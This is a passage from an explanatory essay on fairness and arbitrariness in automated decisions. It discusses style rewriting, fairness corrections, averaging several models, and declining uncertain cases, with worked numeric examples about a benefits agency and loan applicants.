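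Individual decisions did not become detectably more stable. This makes sense because a standard rewrite is just another wording, and a slightly different rewrite might have won money. When Priest rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and took a majority vote, the chance that two versions got different monetary decisions fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

Rewriting can also create a new gap between groups. Jev had slightly favoured the styles of older and college-educated people, but after the rewrite it slightly favoured those of younger and less educated people. The standard style may also hide distress that a firm should notice, so Priest recommends keeping the original letter for the record and for human reviewers.

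### Equalising groups can add arbitrariness

Long and colleagues found in 2023 that correcting a model to make its error rates more equal across groups can make its individual predictions more arbitrary. They trained models on the same data with ten different random seeds and then applied several standard corrections. The uncorrected random forests that predicted students' performance mostly agreed. After one correction, the predictions were consistent across models for about half the students, but for about 20% they were comparable to a coin flip.

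On Brazilian exam data, the corrections reduced the average gap in true and false positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But two of the methods also made scores vary much more between random seeds for the less stable half of the students, and the usual measures did not show this.

Adding a requirement can make models disagree more. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 makes the fewest mistakes but leaves the gap between groups too wide. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 both bring the gap within the limit, and each makes the same number of mistakes. The requirement has replaced one best threshold with two, and the decision for everyone with a score between 0.4 and 0.6 depends on which one the developer picks.

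A later test supports the finding. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied seven corrections to ten prediction tasks. They measured the share of people about whom at least one of several similarly accurate models disagreed with the others. The corrections raised this share in 64 of the 70 combinations, left it unchanged in four and lowered it in two. On census income data, it rose from 17% to between 28% and 47%, depending on the correction. One correction reduced disagreement on one task and nearly tripled it on another. The measure counts a person even if only one model differs from the rest, so these figures overstate how often two models picked at random would disagree.

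Requiring similar error rates across groups doesn't have to make models disagree more. Singh and Castillo found similarly accurate models for Catalan prisons that met this requirement, and two of them still agreed 91% of the time. Singh and Castillo suggest calculating agreement only among models that meet such requirements, to show how much arbitrariness would remain after the correction.

Chance can also make a correction look better than it is. Ganesh and colleagues found that the ranking of the seven methods changed with the dataset and the training settings. When they tried many settings for each method, several did about equally well on almost every dataset. An agency that compares two corrections using one run of each may choose the one that did better by chance.

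### Averaging keeps the remaining errors on the same people

Long and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of several corrected models. On the Brazilian data, averages of 30 models varied no more between seeds than single uncorrected models did. On the student performance data, 17 were enough. The averages also kept the group gap small, although Long and colleagues couldn't prove that they always would. They proved that the chance of two averages differing widely falls exponentially as models are added, but the guarantee is loose. With 1,000 models in each average, it still allows a chance of about 2.7% that the averages differ by 0.1 or more.

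Averaging or voting removes chance, but it doesn't always remove errors. Suppose that 100 of the agency's honest claimants each have a 20% chance of being wrongly flagged by any one model, another 100 have a 60% chance, and the remaining 600 are never flagged. One model will wrongly flag about 80 people. If 101 independent models vote, the first 100 people will almost certainly be cleared, but about 98 of the second 100 will lose their payments, so the total number of wrong flags rises from 80 to 98. The vote also cuts each person's chance of being cleared in the second group from 40% to about 2%, and it will flag nearly all of them again next year.

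### Declining to decide uncertain cases

A system can instead leave cases undecided when it isn't confident, as Cooper and colleagues' panels did when too few models agreed. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and texts in which models rely on misleading clues. Leaving the least certain cases undecided raised average accuracy on every dataset, but it often did little for the group with the lowest accuracy, and on one dataset it lowered that group's accuracy. On a language task, leaving half the cases undecided raised the lowest group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-lowest group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

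Withholding a model's low-confidence predictions can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy for one group, if the model makes many high-confidence errors in that group. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 people in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. Its confidence is low for 20 people in A and 40 in B, and ten of those predictions in each group are wrong. Withholding these 60 predictions leaves 80 in A, all correct, and 60 in B, of which 30 are correct. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 79%, while accuracy in B falls from 60% to 50%.

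Later tests show that the effect varies. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three newer image models on pictures of birds, some with misleading backgrounds. When the models answered about 80% of cases overall, their answer rate was 13 to 22 percentage points lower in the group they declined most often. Using a different measure of confidence reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but caused more errors. On a second dataset, of everyday objects and animals, the same measure raised the error rate in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

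Sahoo and colleagues also compared each measure with a simple alternative, mixing random numbers into the original confidence score. This spreads the undecided cases more evenly across groups but makes the score less useful. A new measure is worth adopting only if it does better than this alternative, and for one of the three models on the second dataset it didn't.

In other fields the burden has been fairly even. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how students will answer maths questions. The models declined 19% to 22% of cases among girls, boys and students who didn't give a gender. They declined more cases among older students, probably because those students get harder questions. Priest detected no difference between social styles when Jev referred its most uncertain 20% of cases.

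Jones and colleagues found that declining cases improved accuracy in every group if they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. Other methods change which cases the system declines. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes one that also declines predictions that appear discriminatory. It reduced differences between groups in both false positives and false negatives on recidivism data from Wisconsin. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes declining only when the data contain good evidence against both possible answers for people of a certain kind, so a shortage of data about a small group would not be enough. But the system would then decide some of that group's cases on thin evidence, which Cen and Raghavan's right to be an exception is meant to prevent.

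How much this matters depends on what happens to the people whose cases the model doesn't decide. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider loan applicants whose cases go to a loan officer without the model's prediction. If a group is under-represented in the data, more of its members will wait longer and get a decision that depends on which officer they see. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act. They prefer showing the officer every prediction, with a yellow flag on uncertain ones, but acknowledge that people often misread such warnings and that decisions may not improve.

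The benefits agency could limit the harm by paying undecided claimants until the review is over, as it could with flagged ones. If it suspended payments to undecided claimants instead, and the system left more people in B undecided, that group would lose more in payments.
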